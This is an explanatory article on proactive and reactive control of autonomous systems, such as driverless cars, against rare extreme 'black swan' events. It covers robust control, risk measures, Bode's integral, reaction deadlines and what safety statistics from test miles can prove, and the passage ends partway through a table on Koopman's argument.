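# Proactive and reactive control for rare extreme events in autonomous systems

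## What counts as a black swan, and what proactive and reactive control mean

Proactive and reactive control are two ways to protect an autonomous system, such as a driverless car, a drone or an automated power network, against rare events with extreme consequences. Proactive control takes effect before the event, through permanent safety margins or actions taken in response to a forecast. Reactive control starts once the event has begun. Engineers routinely use both against ordinary problems. Extreme events that nobody planned for are harder to handle, because most forecasts, alarms and emergency routines are designed around a list of what might go wrong.

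### A car at a dark traffic light

Suppose a driverless car comes to a junction where the traffic light has lost power. The car's controller is the software that turns measurements from cameras and other sensors into commands for the steering, brakes and motor. After each command it measures again, compares the car's position and speed with the intended ones, and corrects the difference. Engineers call this loop feedback. A disturbance is anything that acts on the system from outside and that the controller does not choose, such as a gust of wind, a patch of ice, a driver who pushes in or, here, the dead light. The same description fits a drone or a power station. Gutfraind (2023), in *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty*, describes such a setup in terms of the system, its environment, the inputs that a decision-maker can influence and the outputs the decision-maker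 wants. He adds that the decision-maker often observes only part of the system and is unsure of the laws that govern it.

Feedback handles a gust well because the error shows in the measurements while it is still small. It helps much less at a dead traffic light, where no small steering correction can settle who may cross first, so the controller needs a rule written beforehand. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, wrote a rule that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver halts and then goes in turn. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's statement on a power cut in San Francisco that December, a car will also occasionally request a confirmation check before it chooses.

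Engineers write such rules for the operational design domain, the stated range of roads, weather, traffic and other conditions in which they intend the system to work. The limits of this domain differ from the limits of what the engineers foresaw. They may foresee heavy snow, for example, but leave it outside a car's domain, and the operator then keeps the fleet in the depot when it snows. A disaster can also start well inside the domain, on a dry road in daylight, from an unforeseen combination of ordinary things.

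### Black swans and grey swans

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former trader, popularized the term "black swan" with his 2007 book *The Black Swan*. The book opens with people in the Old World, who had seen only white swans and were certain there were no others until the discovery of Australia. Taleb gives a black swan event three attributes: it is an outlier, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility; its impact is extreme; and people explain it afterwards in ways that make it look predictable. The third attribute doesn't give engineers anything to design against, but it matters when reading accident reports, because a chain of causes that looks obvious in the report may not have been apparent the day before.

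For control engineering, it is useful to define a black swan more narrowly, as an event with extreme consequences that the people responsible for a system did not foresee or thought impossible. A grey swan is an extreme event that they knew was possible but judged unlikely. GARP, an association of risk professionals, quotes Taleb drawing a similar distinction between grey swans, which are extreme events that one can model, and black swans, which are "about unknown unknowns".

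Storm waves are a good example of a grey swan. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), an industry guide, notes that experts understand these waves well enough to estimate what share will reach a given height, and that strength standards for offshore platforms account for extreme waves. Builders know that a wave could still exceed the limit, and they accept that risk.

Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger who was a key contributor to that guide, defines the black swan by what people know. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, calls it an extreme event that comes as a surprise relative to someone's knowledge or beliefs, and he separates three kinds:

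- events unknown to everyone, the "unknown unknowns";
- events unknown to those responsible for the system, although other people know of them;
- events that those responsible did know of, but whose probability they judged negligible, so that they did not believe the events would occur.

The term "unknown unknowns" is older than "black swan" in its current sense. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) trace it to engineering in the 1950s, half a century before Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made it famous at a news briefing.

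In Aven's scheme, whether an event is unforeseen depends on whose knowledge is meant. Taleb likewise says that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators. Aven's scheme places them among events that some people knew of but those responsible for air security did not. A guide from the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association gives the example of John, who drinks every day from a container of water until one day the liquid is poisonous. If John never considered poison, the event was unknown to him, though any chemist could have warned him. If analysts had listed the poison but excluded it on physical grounds that turned out not to hold, the event would count as known but judged negligible. The guide's example of an event unknown to everyone is a new type of virus.

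Real accidents are harder to classify. Until about 1960, engineers believed that natural gas could not explode in the open air. Experiments supported this belief, but they had used too little gas. People had considered the explosion and dismissed it, which suggests "judged negligible", yet nobody had the knowledge that would have corrected them. The 2010 blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig is hard to classify for a different reason. Any risk analysis of drilling includes blowouts, but the analyses lacked this combination of failures: the crew misjudged pressure tests and missed signs of fluid entering the well, a diverter failed to lead the gas away, and a cutting valve failed to seal the well. Each failure was familiar, but an analyst who had written down the whole chain would probably have dismissed it as too improbable.

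Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, consider this broad definition counterproductive for managing risk and would reserve the term for unknown unknowns. If "black swan" also covers hazards that a competent analyst should have found, people can use the term to excuse missing them. There is a practical argument for the wider definition, though. A controller has no more protection against an event its designers dismissed than against one they never imagined, and it can't distinguish the two when they occur. The distinction matters again afterwards, when investigators ask who should have foreseen the event.

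A grey swan differs only slightly from an event judged negligible, and the difference lies in what the designers did with their estimate. The same freak wave is a grey swan if an engineer sizes the platform's legs to account for it, and a black swan if the engineer leaves it out of the analysis. The number of systems in operation can also change how an event is classified. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association notes that a probability of 1 in 10,000 for one installation becomes about 1 in 100 for a hundred installations. An operator who has judged a risk negligible for a single car may therefore not have shown that it is negligible for a fleet.

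### When someone designs the response, and what triggers it

A spare tyre is hard to classify as proactive or reactive, because the owner buys it before the puncture and uses it after. To resolve this, we can ask when people design the response and what triggers it.

| Response | When people design it | What sets it off | Example for a driverless car | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent margin | Before the event | Nothing; it is always in force | A longer gap to the car ahead than normal braking needs | Proactive |
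| Forecast-triggered action | Before the event | A forecast of the event | Returning to the depot on a storm warning | Proactive |
| Prepared fallback | Before the event | Detection of the event | Treating a dark signal as a four-way stop | Reactive |
| Improvised response | After the event has begun | The event or its first effects | A way round the obstacle that nobody planned | Reactive |

The trigger determines whether control is proactive or reactive, so the spare tyre is reactive, as a prepared fallback. The most common fallback in driverless cars is to stop. Fortune (2025) reports that developers generally program the cars to do this when they are unsure, which is cruder than Waymo's rule for dark signals. A single incident can involve several rows of the table. For example, the channel through which a Waymo car requests a confirmation check is a prepared fallback, but the answer has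 to be improvised if the situation is new.

The four responses require different amounts of foresight. A margin requires a rough guess at how severe the trouble will be, but almost no knowledge of its cause. Thick steel resists any impact up to its strength, whether from a wave, a drifting ship or something no one foresaw. A fallback such as stopping requires only a sign that something is wrong, and it helps as long as standing still is safer than moving. A forecast requires much more. *Context-Aware Proactive Self-Adaptation* (2026), a paper on software that adjusts itself while running, divides forecast-triggered action into three steps: use past data to predict how the environment will change, predict whether the system will still meet its goals, and plan an adjustment before it fails to. Each step needs data on the kind of change in question, so this method can't anticipate an event unknown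 to everyone unless the event shares early signs with a familiar one. Improvisation requires the least foresight but the most time, and a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour has very little time to respond.

Proactive measures are also harder to judge, because one that works often leaves no event to count. Taleb imagines a legislator who manages to require locked, bulletproof cockpit doors on every airline from 10 September 2001. The law, a permanent margin in the terms above, prevents the next day's attacks, and the legislator gets only complaints about the cost. An emergency response leaves a record and sometimes a hero, so counts of dramatic rescues will tend to make reactive control look better than it is.

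Other papers draw the line differently. *Context-Aware Proactive Self-Adaptation* classifies an adaptation by whether it happens before or after the need for it arises. *6G Resilience* (2025), a white paper on future mobile networks, counts a backup path as proactive if engineers install it before a link fails, and calls recovery reactive only if the network finds spare capacity after the failure. Under this definition, a prepared fallback becomes proactive instead of reactive. But the white paper then defines proactive actions as those taken before an event and reactive ones as those triggered after it. The backup path fits both descriptions, because engineers install it before the failure but traffic moves onto it only afterward. According to the white paper, preparation gives fast recovery but ties up equipment, while reactive schemes use far less equipment but recover more slowly and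 cannot guarantee that every service will be restored.

Gutfraind draws yet another distinction, between "structural" strategies, which change the design of the system at risk, and "reactive" ones, which improve the response to events. He collected more than 110 strategies against uncertainty from fields as far apart as electrical engineering and counter-terrorism. He classes early warning systems as reactive, although they work ahead of the event, and contingency planning as structural. His catalogue lists 39 structural strategies and 10 reactive ones, but he was looking for variety rather than drawing a sample, so the ratio does not show how often engineers use either kind. He observes that both kinds need design and planning beforehand, so "reactive" in this literature does not necessarily mean "unprepared".

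### Zhu's three stages

If reactive control needs preparation, someone has to decide how much to prepare. Quanyan Zhu, an engineer at New York University, builds his account of resilient control around that decision. *Control Challenges* (Zhu, 2020) distinguishes planning before the system runs, operation while it runs, and recovery after an event that the plan did not cover.

During planning, engineers invest in spare sensors and generators and design contingency controllers for a chosen set of events. During operation, the system uses these resources. If a sensor fails and a spare is ready, the controller switches to it and performance does not drop. The recovery stage begins when an event outside the chosen set occurs. Performance falls, then returns to its old level or an acceptable one. Zhu measures resilience at this stage by the total performance lost after the event, so a shallow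 dip that lasts for days can count as worse than a deep one that lasts a minute.

His example is a team of mobile robots that must stay in radio contact while an attacker jams some of their links. The operator does not know how many links the attacker can jam, and at each time step $k$ solves

$$\max_{x(k+c)} \; \min_{e \in E} \; \lambda_2\big(e,\, x(k+c)\big).$$

Here $x(k+c)$ is the robots' positions at the next decision, a time $c$ later, and $E$ is the set of attacks that the operator anticipates. The algebraic connectivity, $\lambda_2$, is computed from the matrix that describes the network. It is positive when the network is connected and zero when the network has split into separate parts. The operator picks the positions that give the highest $\lambda_2$ under the worst attack in $E$.

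For example, three robots standing in a line have two links and a $\lambda_2$ of 1. Jamming either link splits the team and reduces $\lambda_2$ to 0. If the robots stand close enough to form a triangle with three links, $\lambda_2$ is 3, and it is still 1 after the loss of any single link. An operator who anticipates one jammed link therefore chooses the triangle, and the team stays connected after the attack. If the attacker jams two links, one robot is cut off despite this plan, and the next round of the calculation has to repair the network as well as prepare for further attacks.

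According to Zhu, how well that repair goes depends on resources funded in advance. In his example, an attacker has taken over a centrifuge's control system. The operator can detect the intrusion and reboot, but the cost of rebooting depends on whether computing capacity and staff are available for a fast response. Someone may therefore think of a remedy during the emergency, but the spare machine and staff it requires will be there only if they were already in the budget.

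Zhu acknowledges that preparing for many events is expensive, and he advises engineers to select those with high impact and high frequency first. This is sensible for most purposes, but it gives lower priority to grey swans, which have high impact and low frequency, and leaves out black swans entirely. In his scheme, protection against black swans comes from a general stock of spare capacity and people, which engineers would have to pay for without being able to name the event that justifies it. His chapter also deals mainly with attackers, who look for the weakest link. Because storms don't seek out weaknesses, planning for the worst case within $E$ may overspend on protection against nature, and it doesn't help when a storm lies outside $E$.

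*Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) divides resilience into proactive, responsive and retrospective parts. The retrospective part, which Zhu's earlier stages don't emphasise, is a system's capacity to learn from an incident and change. Once investigators have described a black swan, operators can include it in their next plan as a grey swan, provided they see that the description applies to their own system.

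## What control theory can guarantee, and where the guarantee ends

Once operators learn of a new kind of event, they can add it to their next controller's disturbance set, the range of disturbances for which engineers prove the controller's guarantee. The jamming attacks that Zhu's robot operator anticipated formed one such set. Robust control is the branch of control theory that searches for the controller with the best worst-case performance over a given disturbance set.

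### A guarantee inside a chosen set

In symbols, the designer solves

$$\min_{K}\;\max_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\;J(K,w),$$

where $K$ is the controller, $w$ the disturbance, $\mathcal{W}$ the disturbance set and $J$ the cost, such as the distance by which a drone strays from its path. The maximum picks out the most harmful disturbance for each controller, and the minimum picks the controller for which that harm is smallest.

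A rod balanced upright on a hand is simple enough to work through on paper. Call its tilt $x$. The further the rod leans, the faster it falls, so the tilt grows at a rate $ax$ if nobody intervenes. The hand adds a correction $u$ of at most strength $U$, and a draught adds a push $w$:

$$x' = ax + u + w, \qquad |u|\le U.$$

Here $x'$ is the rate at which the tilt changes. The designer first chooses the disturbance set, say every draught whose strength never exceeds $D$, however it varies over time. She then finds the correction that keeps the worst-case tilt smallest, which is to push against the lean at full strength $U$. Under the worst draught in the set, the tilt then changes at a rate $ax - U + D$, which is negative as long as $x$ is below $(U-D)/a$. A rod that starts within this limit therefore stays within it under any draught in the set.

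With $a = 1$ per second, $U = 1$ and $D = 0.4$, the limit is a tilt of 0.6. If a steady draught of 0.5 blows, which is slightly stronger than the designer allowed for, a rod that starts at a tilt of 0.55 falls even though it started inside the limit. A rod that starts at 0.3 still recovers. A disturbance outside the set doesn't always cause a failure, but the guarantee no longer applies.

She could choose a larger set, but every increase in $D$ shrinks the range of tilts her guarantee covers, and when $D$ equals $U$ it covers none. Power engineers face the same limit. *Two-Stage Robust Optimal Operation of Distribution Networks* (2024) simulated a local power network with uncertain renewable supply and demand. The uncertainty the network could absorb rose steadily with the extra budget until the factor that sets this budget reached about 0.4. It then levelled off because the operator had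 no more resources to use, and only more equipment would have raised it further.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

A worst-case design ignores how likely each disturbance is, so it can perform poorly in ordinary operation. A design that minimises average cost requires knowing those probabilities. Distributionally robust control is a compromise between the two. *Distributionally Robust Control with Constraints on Linear Unidimensional Projections* (Tzikas, Fiechtner and colleagues, 2025) describes it as minimising the expected cost under the most adverse probability distribution in an ambiguity set, a collection of candidate distributions.

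Designers build this collection in different ways. Al Taha and Bitar (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets*, include every noise distribution whose mean and covariance (its variances and correlations) are close to nominal values. Others include every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the recorded data. This distance is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it must move. In the simplest version, moving a probability of 0.001 from a loss of 0 to a loss of 1,000 counts as a distance of 1.

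*The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (2026) gives a bound on what can go wrong inside such a set, for linear systems with quadratic costs:

$$\text{worst-case cost} \;\le\; \text{cost under the recorded data}\times\left(1+\frac{\bar\rho}{\lambda_{\min}}\right).$$

Here $\bar\rho$ is the largest possible difference between the true covariance and the recorded one, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the recorded variance in the direction with the least noise. If that variance is 2 and the covariance is off by at most 0.5, the cost exceeds the estimate by at most 25%.

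The bound helps only if the true distribution lies in the set. The same paper derives a radius for which this holds with high probability, given the number of samples. *Distributionally robust two-stage model predictive control* (2026) calls this condition a "fundamental postulate" of the approach. The statistics assume that the samples come from the distribution the system will face, so the guarantee no longer holds if conditions change after the engineers collect the data. The 2026 paper also restricts its candidate distributions to a fixed range of disturbances, and *Distributionally Robust Shape and Topology Optimization* (2025), on the design of structures, assumes a bounded set of outcomes for the same kind of calculation. An outcome outside the range has probability zero under every candidate distribution, however large the designer makes the radius.

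### Averaging over the worst cases

A designer can also change the quantity that the controller minimises. Value at risk at the 1% level is the loss that only 1% of cases exceed. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in that worst 1%. CVaR is never smaller than value at risk, so a controller that keeps CVaR below a limit also keeps the chance of exceeding the limit at or below 1%. *Distributionally Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control for Stochastic LTI Systems* (2026) uses CVaR for this reason.

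Value at risk is a poor target on its own. According to *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (2018), it has "the poorest possible robustness in the context of optimization". Solutions that minimise it have a jump in loss at the threshold, so a small model error can push a large loss across that threshold.

Suppose an operator has a 0.001 probability of losing 1,000 and can avoid that risk by paying 2. If she doesn't pay, she loses 1,000 in a tenth of the worst 1% of cases and nothing in the rest, so her average loss over the worst 1% is 100.

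| Criterion | Exposed, event in the model | Exposed, event missing from the model | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Value at risk (1%) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| CVaR (worst 1%) | 100 | 0 | 2 |
| Largest possible loss | 1,000 | 0 | 2 |

An operator who minimises expected loss forgoes protection, because the expected loss is 1 without it and 2 with it. An operator who minimises CVaR chooses protection whenever CVaR averages over less than the worst half of cases, because the average loss without protection then exceeds 2. Value at risk does not reflect the event, because the event's probability of 0.001 puts it beyond the threshold.

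If the event is missing from the model, however, all four criteria recommend exposure, because risk aversion gives more weight to the bad outcomes in the model and this model has none. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (2024) formally defines this case for learning systems as a combination of situation and action that has a small but positive probability in the world but that the agent treats as impossible.

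An ambiguity set can account for an event that the model omits. Suppose the model contains no losses, but the designer admits every distribution within a Wasserstein distance of 1. The set then includes a distribution with a 0.001 chance of losing 1,000, and the worst CVaR is again 100. A radius slightly above 0.02 would be enough to justify paying 2 for protection. But the designer must have included losses of that size among the possible outcomes, and she must know which protection would prevent them. She can do this for a vague hazard, such as something hitting the platform hard, but not for one whose effects she cannot describe.

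### Bode's integral

Feedback has limits even against disturbances that the designer knows well. Hendrik Bode, an American engineer, found the best-known one in the 1940s while working on amplifiers. To state it, engineers split a disturbance into frequencies, from slow drifts to fast vibrations. The sensitivity $S(j\omega)$ compares the effect of a disturbance at frequency $\omega$ with and without feedback. A magnitude of 0.5 means that feedback halves the effect, and a magnitude of 2 means that it doubles it. Bode's integral, in a later form that also covers unstable systems, is

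$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega \;=\; \pi\sum_k \operatorname{Re}(p_k).$$

The $p_k$ are the system's unstable poles, whose real parts are the rates at which its deviations grow without control. The simple rod has one, equal to $a$. A system that settles by itself has no unstable poles, so the integral is zero.

In that case, reducing disturbances at some frequencies requires amplifying them at others. Suppose a controller halves all disturbances between 0 and 10 radians per second. This contributes $10 \times \ln 0.5$, or about $-6.9$, to the integral, so other frequencies must contribute about $+6.9$. The controller could amplify disturbances by 10% over a band about 73 radians per second wide, or double them over a band 10 radians per second wide. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, since pressing a waterbed down in one place raises it in another. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral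 Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) relates the constraint to how much faster the system responds with feedback than without it.

Bode's sensitivity integral sets a stricter limit on feedback when the system is unstable. Johansson's lecture course at KTH in Stockholm, *EL2520 Control Theory and Practice*, gives an unstable pole of 4.5 radians per second for a one-metre rod as heavy as the hand that balances it. The integral of $\ln|S|$ over frequency must then equal about 14, where $|S|$ is the factor by which feedback scales disturbances. If the hand can respond only up to 30 radians per second, the average of $\ln|S|$ over that range must be at least 0.47, so feedback amplifies disturbances at some frequency by a factor of at least 1.6. If it can respond only up to 15 radians per second, the factor is at least 2.6.

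A similar limit applies to measurement noise. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) proves that, for unstable systems, strongly suppressing the response to this noise in one frequency band leads to a higher peak in the response at other frequencies.

Bode's integral applies only to linear feedback systems whose properties stay constant and whose response fades fast enough at high frequencies. It doesn't cover a stronger frame, which isn't feedback, or nonlinear controllers, including adaptive ones that revise their own settings in operation. The tradeoff it describes is between frequencies, not kinds of event, so it doesn't imply that protection against one danger always increases another. A drone tuned to resist slow gusts may shake more in fast turbulence, but the theorem is no reason to expect a car that handles ice well to handle dead traffic lights badly.

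### Robust yet fragile

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle propose more broadly that optimisation makes systems robust to the uncertainties their designers planned for but hypersensitive to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances. This idea is usually shortened to "robust yet fragile".

Carlson and Doyle's main model is a forest on a 32 by 32 grid, where each site has a tree or is empty. A spark burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it. The forester knows where sparks tend to land and wants the highest yield, meaning the most trees left after the fire. In a randomly planted forest, the yield rises with density until the trees join into one large cluster, and then the yield collapses. Carlson and Doyle instead added trees one at a time, always at the site that most improved the expected yield. The forest grew into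 compact patches separated by firebreaks, and on average more than 90% of the grid still held trees after a fire.

The patches are small where sparks are common and large where sparks are rare. The optimisation that produced the high yield also created two weaknesses. If sparks start to land evenly across the grid, the large patches burn more often than the small ones, and a single tree in the wrong place is enough to carry fire across a firebreak.

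Researchers disagree about how much of this a designer has to accept. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, kept the forest model but made the forester averse to large losses. On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, the mean yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with moderate aversion and to 0.888 with strong aversion, while the risk of losing the whole forest disappeared. They conjecture that the smaller patches would also limit the damage from misplaced trees and shifted sparks, and they caution that the loss of yield could be larger in other models. Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011), in *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, divided the forest among several owners who each pursued their own interest. With an intermediate number of owners, the forest withstood the expected sparks and was "not very fragile" to a change in them. So even within the model,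 extreme fragility depends on a single planner who cares only about average yield.

Carlson and Doyle extend their argument beyond the model by analogy. They stress that their forest is "emphatically not" a realistic picture of any particular system, but point to similar features in power grids, computer networks and living cells. They go further in *Complexity and robustness* (2002), claiming that the highly structured interior of such systems and their robust yet fragile behaviour are "inevitably intertwined", and not accidents of evolution or engineering design. Csete and Doyle's *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity* (2002) compares organisms with Lego and with the Boeing 777, which has 150,000 subsystem modules and roughly 1,000 computers. They note that a motorised Lego car without a control system simply drives, but one with a small bug in its collision avoidance might seek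 out collisions. Alderson and Doyle argue more generally in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (2010) that engineers add complexity to make systems robust, and that this complexity can create new fragility.

None of these comparisons derives an airliner's fragility from the forest model or measures how much fragility a given safeguard adds. The model also fits real forests poorly. Newman and colleagues note that the frequency of fires falls with size much more slowly in fire records than in their solution. The idea can be tested directly, however. In *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms* (2008), Nayak, Salim and colleagues varied the parameters of three computer models of cell division to find which mechanisms were fragile, and linked these to the targets of cancer drugs in clinical trials. For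 autonomous vehicles, the idea is a good reason to inspect whatever a design optimises most aggressively, but it is not a proven result like Bode's theorem.

### The deadline for reaction

A reactive controller also has to act in time, and for an unstable system we can calculate how long it has. For the rod without the draught, $x' = ax + u$ with $|u| \le U$. At a tilt of $U/a$, the strongest correction exactly cancels the fall. Beyond this point the rod falls whatever the hand does, so recovery is possible only while $|x| < U/a$.

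Now a shock tips the rod to $x_0$. Until the hand responds, $u$ is zero and the tilt grows as $x_0 e^{at}$. Setting this equal to $U/a$ and solving for the time gives the deadline:

$$t^* = \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{U}{a\,x_0}.$$

| Shock $x_0$ (with $a = 1$ per second) | Time left with $U = 1$ | Time left with $U = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 s | 3.0 s |
| 0.5 | 0.7 s | 1.4 s |
| 1 | none | 0.7 s |

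Detection, decision and the start of the correction must all happen within this time. Starting just before the deadline is risky because recovery is then slow. At full strength with $U = 1$, the hand needs 0.7 seconds to bring the rod upright from a tilt of 0.5, but 4.6 seconds from a tilt of 0.99, and any further push during those 4.6 seconds can make the rod fall.

Doubling $U$ beforehand adds 0.7 seconds whatever the size of the shock, so a permanent margin, a proactive measure, gives a reactive one more time to work. Because of the logarithm, however, long delays require a very large $U$. To have ten seconds after a shock of 0.1, instead of 2.3, the designer would need a $U$ of about 2,200. Making the system less unstable is far more effective, since halving $a$ extends the 2.3 seconds to 6.0. If the shock also damages the means of response and halves $U$, the available time falls by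 0.7 seconds.

Real deadlines can be much shorter. For his one-metre rod, Johansson gives a required response time of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and doubling the hand's strength would extend that by only about 0.15 seconds. Stein's *Respect the unstable* (2003) warns engineers about this combination of instability, limited control strength and constraints on sensitivity, and says that inadequate control systems in such cases "have led to deaths".

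A stopped car's state doesn't diverge on its own, so $a$ is zero and this deadline disappears. This is a large part of why stopping is an attractive fallback, although the surrounding traffic can still impose another deadline. A drone that needs constant correction to stay level can't pause this way in mid-air.

### States that control can avoid and states it cannot escape

Unlike the rod, which falls when it strays too far from where it should be, a group of agents can get into trouble by drawing too close together. Piccoli, Pouradier Duteil and Trélat (2018), in *Sparse control of Hegselmann-Krause models*, studied a model of opinions in which each agent drifts towards the others, and asked when an outside controller of limited strength can stop them all from reaching the same point. Piccoli (2023), in *Control of multi-agent systems*, calls this point of full agreement the black swan,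 and gives the example of a stock market in which everyone decides to sell.

The answer depends on how the pull between two agents changes with the distance $s$ between them. Call this pull $g(s)$, and let $M$ be the total strength of the controller. With just two agents, the best strategy is to push them apart, and the distance then changes at the rate

$$s' = M - g(s).$$

If the pull weakens as the agents approach each other, as with $g(s) = s$, the controller can overcome it at close range and hold the agents a distance $M$ apart. If they start much further apart, the pull brings them back to this distance whatever the controller does. If the pull instead grows without limit at close range, as with $g(s) = 1/s$, agents more than $1/M$ apart can stay apart forever, but agents closer than that collapse together in finite time. Doubling $M$ halves this threshold, but no finite $M$ reduces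 it to zero.

Piccoli and colleagues proved corresponding results for any number of agents. If the pull vanishes at short range, a controller of any strength can prevent full agreement by pushing only the agent furthest from the group's average at each moment. If the pull becomes infinite at short range, then for every controller there is a "black hole", a region around agreement that no permitted action can get the agents out of. If the pull fades to nothing at long range, there is a safety region where the controller can keep all agents apart indefinitely. No such region exists if the pull grows without limit at long range, and at least two agents eventually come within a fixed distance of each other.

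When the pull stays constant at 1, a controller weaker than 1 cannot prevent collapse once the agents are close enough, while one stronger than the number of agents can hold a safety region. The theorems don't cover strengths in between. For some pulls, a weak controller has no safe starting point. For example, with $g(s) = s + 1/s$, which is strong at both short and long range, the agents end in full agreement from every starting position if the controller's strength $M$ is below about 0.7.

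For a fleet operator, these theorems support acting early, since a controller that is strong enough at a distance may be useless at close range. But they require the controller to observe every agent's position and its designer to have specified the state to avoid, which makes that state a grey swan at most. The designer must also know the pull at close range, which an operator will not have measured if its agents have always kept their distance.

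## What past data can say about events that have not yet happened

An operator whose agents have always kept their distance still has a record of what they did at that distance, just as a robotaxi company has a record of millions of uneventful miles. Statisticians have several methods for drawing conclusions from such records about events the records don't contain. All of these methods assume that the future will resemble the past in some respect, and they fail when it doesn't.

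### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a car has a probability $p$ of a fatal crash on any given mile, independently of every other mile. The chance that it drives $n$ miles without one is $(1-p)^n$. A long clean record is unlikely if $p$ is high, so we can reject every value of $p$ that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest value we can't reject satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

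Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 trials, the bound is about 0.3%. An event that did not occur in the last $n$ miles could therefore still happen about three times, on average, in the next $n$.

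In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

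Other goals require even more driving. Measuring a death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't demonstrate safety through test driving alone, and recommended adding other methods such as simulation and accelerated testing. Both Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, had made this argument in aerospace almost a quarter of a century earlier. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, complains that the report mentions neither pair.

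Ten years after the RAND report, Waymo has nearly driven the 275 million miles. It reports over 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It also reports 841 fewer injury crashes than it would expect from human drivers, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. For crashes with a serious injury or worse, it reports a reduction of 95%.

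This is plenty of driving to compare injury rates. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 161 million miles would be enough to detect a 20% improvement on the human injury rate, and Waymo reports a much larger improvement. The remaining doubts are about the comparison, which Waymo made itself. Waymo uses benchmarks for human drivers on surface streets, while the benchmark in Kalra and Paddock's RAND study covers all American roads and vehicles, including motorcycles.

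The same miles are much weaker evidence about deaths. At the RAND rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 270 million miles, so even a record with none would fall just short of the 95% standard. Waymo also combines fatal and serious injuries in one category, and a large reduction in that category doesn't show that nobody died. Other companies are even harder to assess. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an institute funded by American insurers, gives a crash rate only for Waymo, over about 50 million driverless miles, because the researchers had no mileage data for Waymo's competitors.

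The rule of three also assumes that every mile carries the same risk. But companies change their cars and software as the miles add up. In July 2026, for example, Waymo was starting to run its driving system on a new model, the Hyundai IONIQ 5. Miles driven by the older cars are evidence of the new model's safety only if engineers have good reason to think the change did not increase the risk.

The miles are also not always independent. In a common-cause failure, many units fail at once for the same reason, as when an earthquake stops every car in a city. For this hazard, a thousand cars in one city count as one trial. A company that had operated for four years in each of five cities without an earthquake would have 20 city-years of experience. Its upper bound on the chance of an earthquake would be about 14% per city per year, however many miles its cars had driven.

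### The chance that the next event is of a new kind

An operator that logs the odd situations its cars meet can also estimate how often they will meet one it has never logged. Alan Turing devised the estimate while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If $N_1$ of the kinds of event in a log of $N$ records appear exactly once, then

$$P(\text{next event is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}.$$

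This follows from treating one randomly picked record as the last to arrive. That record would have been new to the operator only if no other record was of the same kind, that is, if it was one of the $N_1$ singletons. The chance of picking a singleton is $N_1/N$.

If a log has 10,000 records and 40 kinds of event that each appear only once, the chance that the next record is of a new kind is about 0.4%, or 1 in 250.

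Because the calculation uses only counts, it doesn't measure severity. The estimate would be 0.4% whether all 40 singletons were harmless, such as a loose horse or a film crew, or one of them was a collapsed bridge. Even if all 40 were harmless, by the rule of three up to about 7% of such one-off events could be harmful. The estimate also depends on how finely the operator sorts its records. Recording each species separately, rather than grouping them all as "animal on the road", raises the number of singletons and therefore the estimate.

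A 0.4% chance of encountering an unseen kind of event may be spread over few kinds or many. If there are 40 unseen kinds, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, another 10,000 records would reveal about 63% of them. If there are 4,000, each with a probability of one in a million, the same number of records would reveal about 1%.

### Fixing one surprise at a time

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, built an argument on this difference in a NASA workshop talk, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018). He imagined two cases in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developer tests it for a billion miles and fixes each problem found.

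| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of any one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
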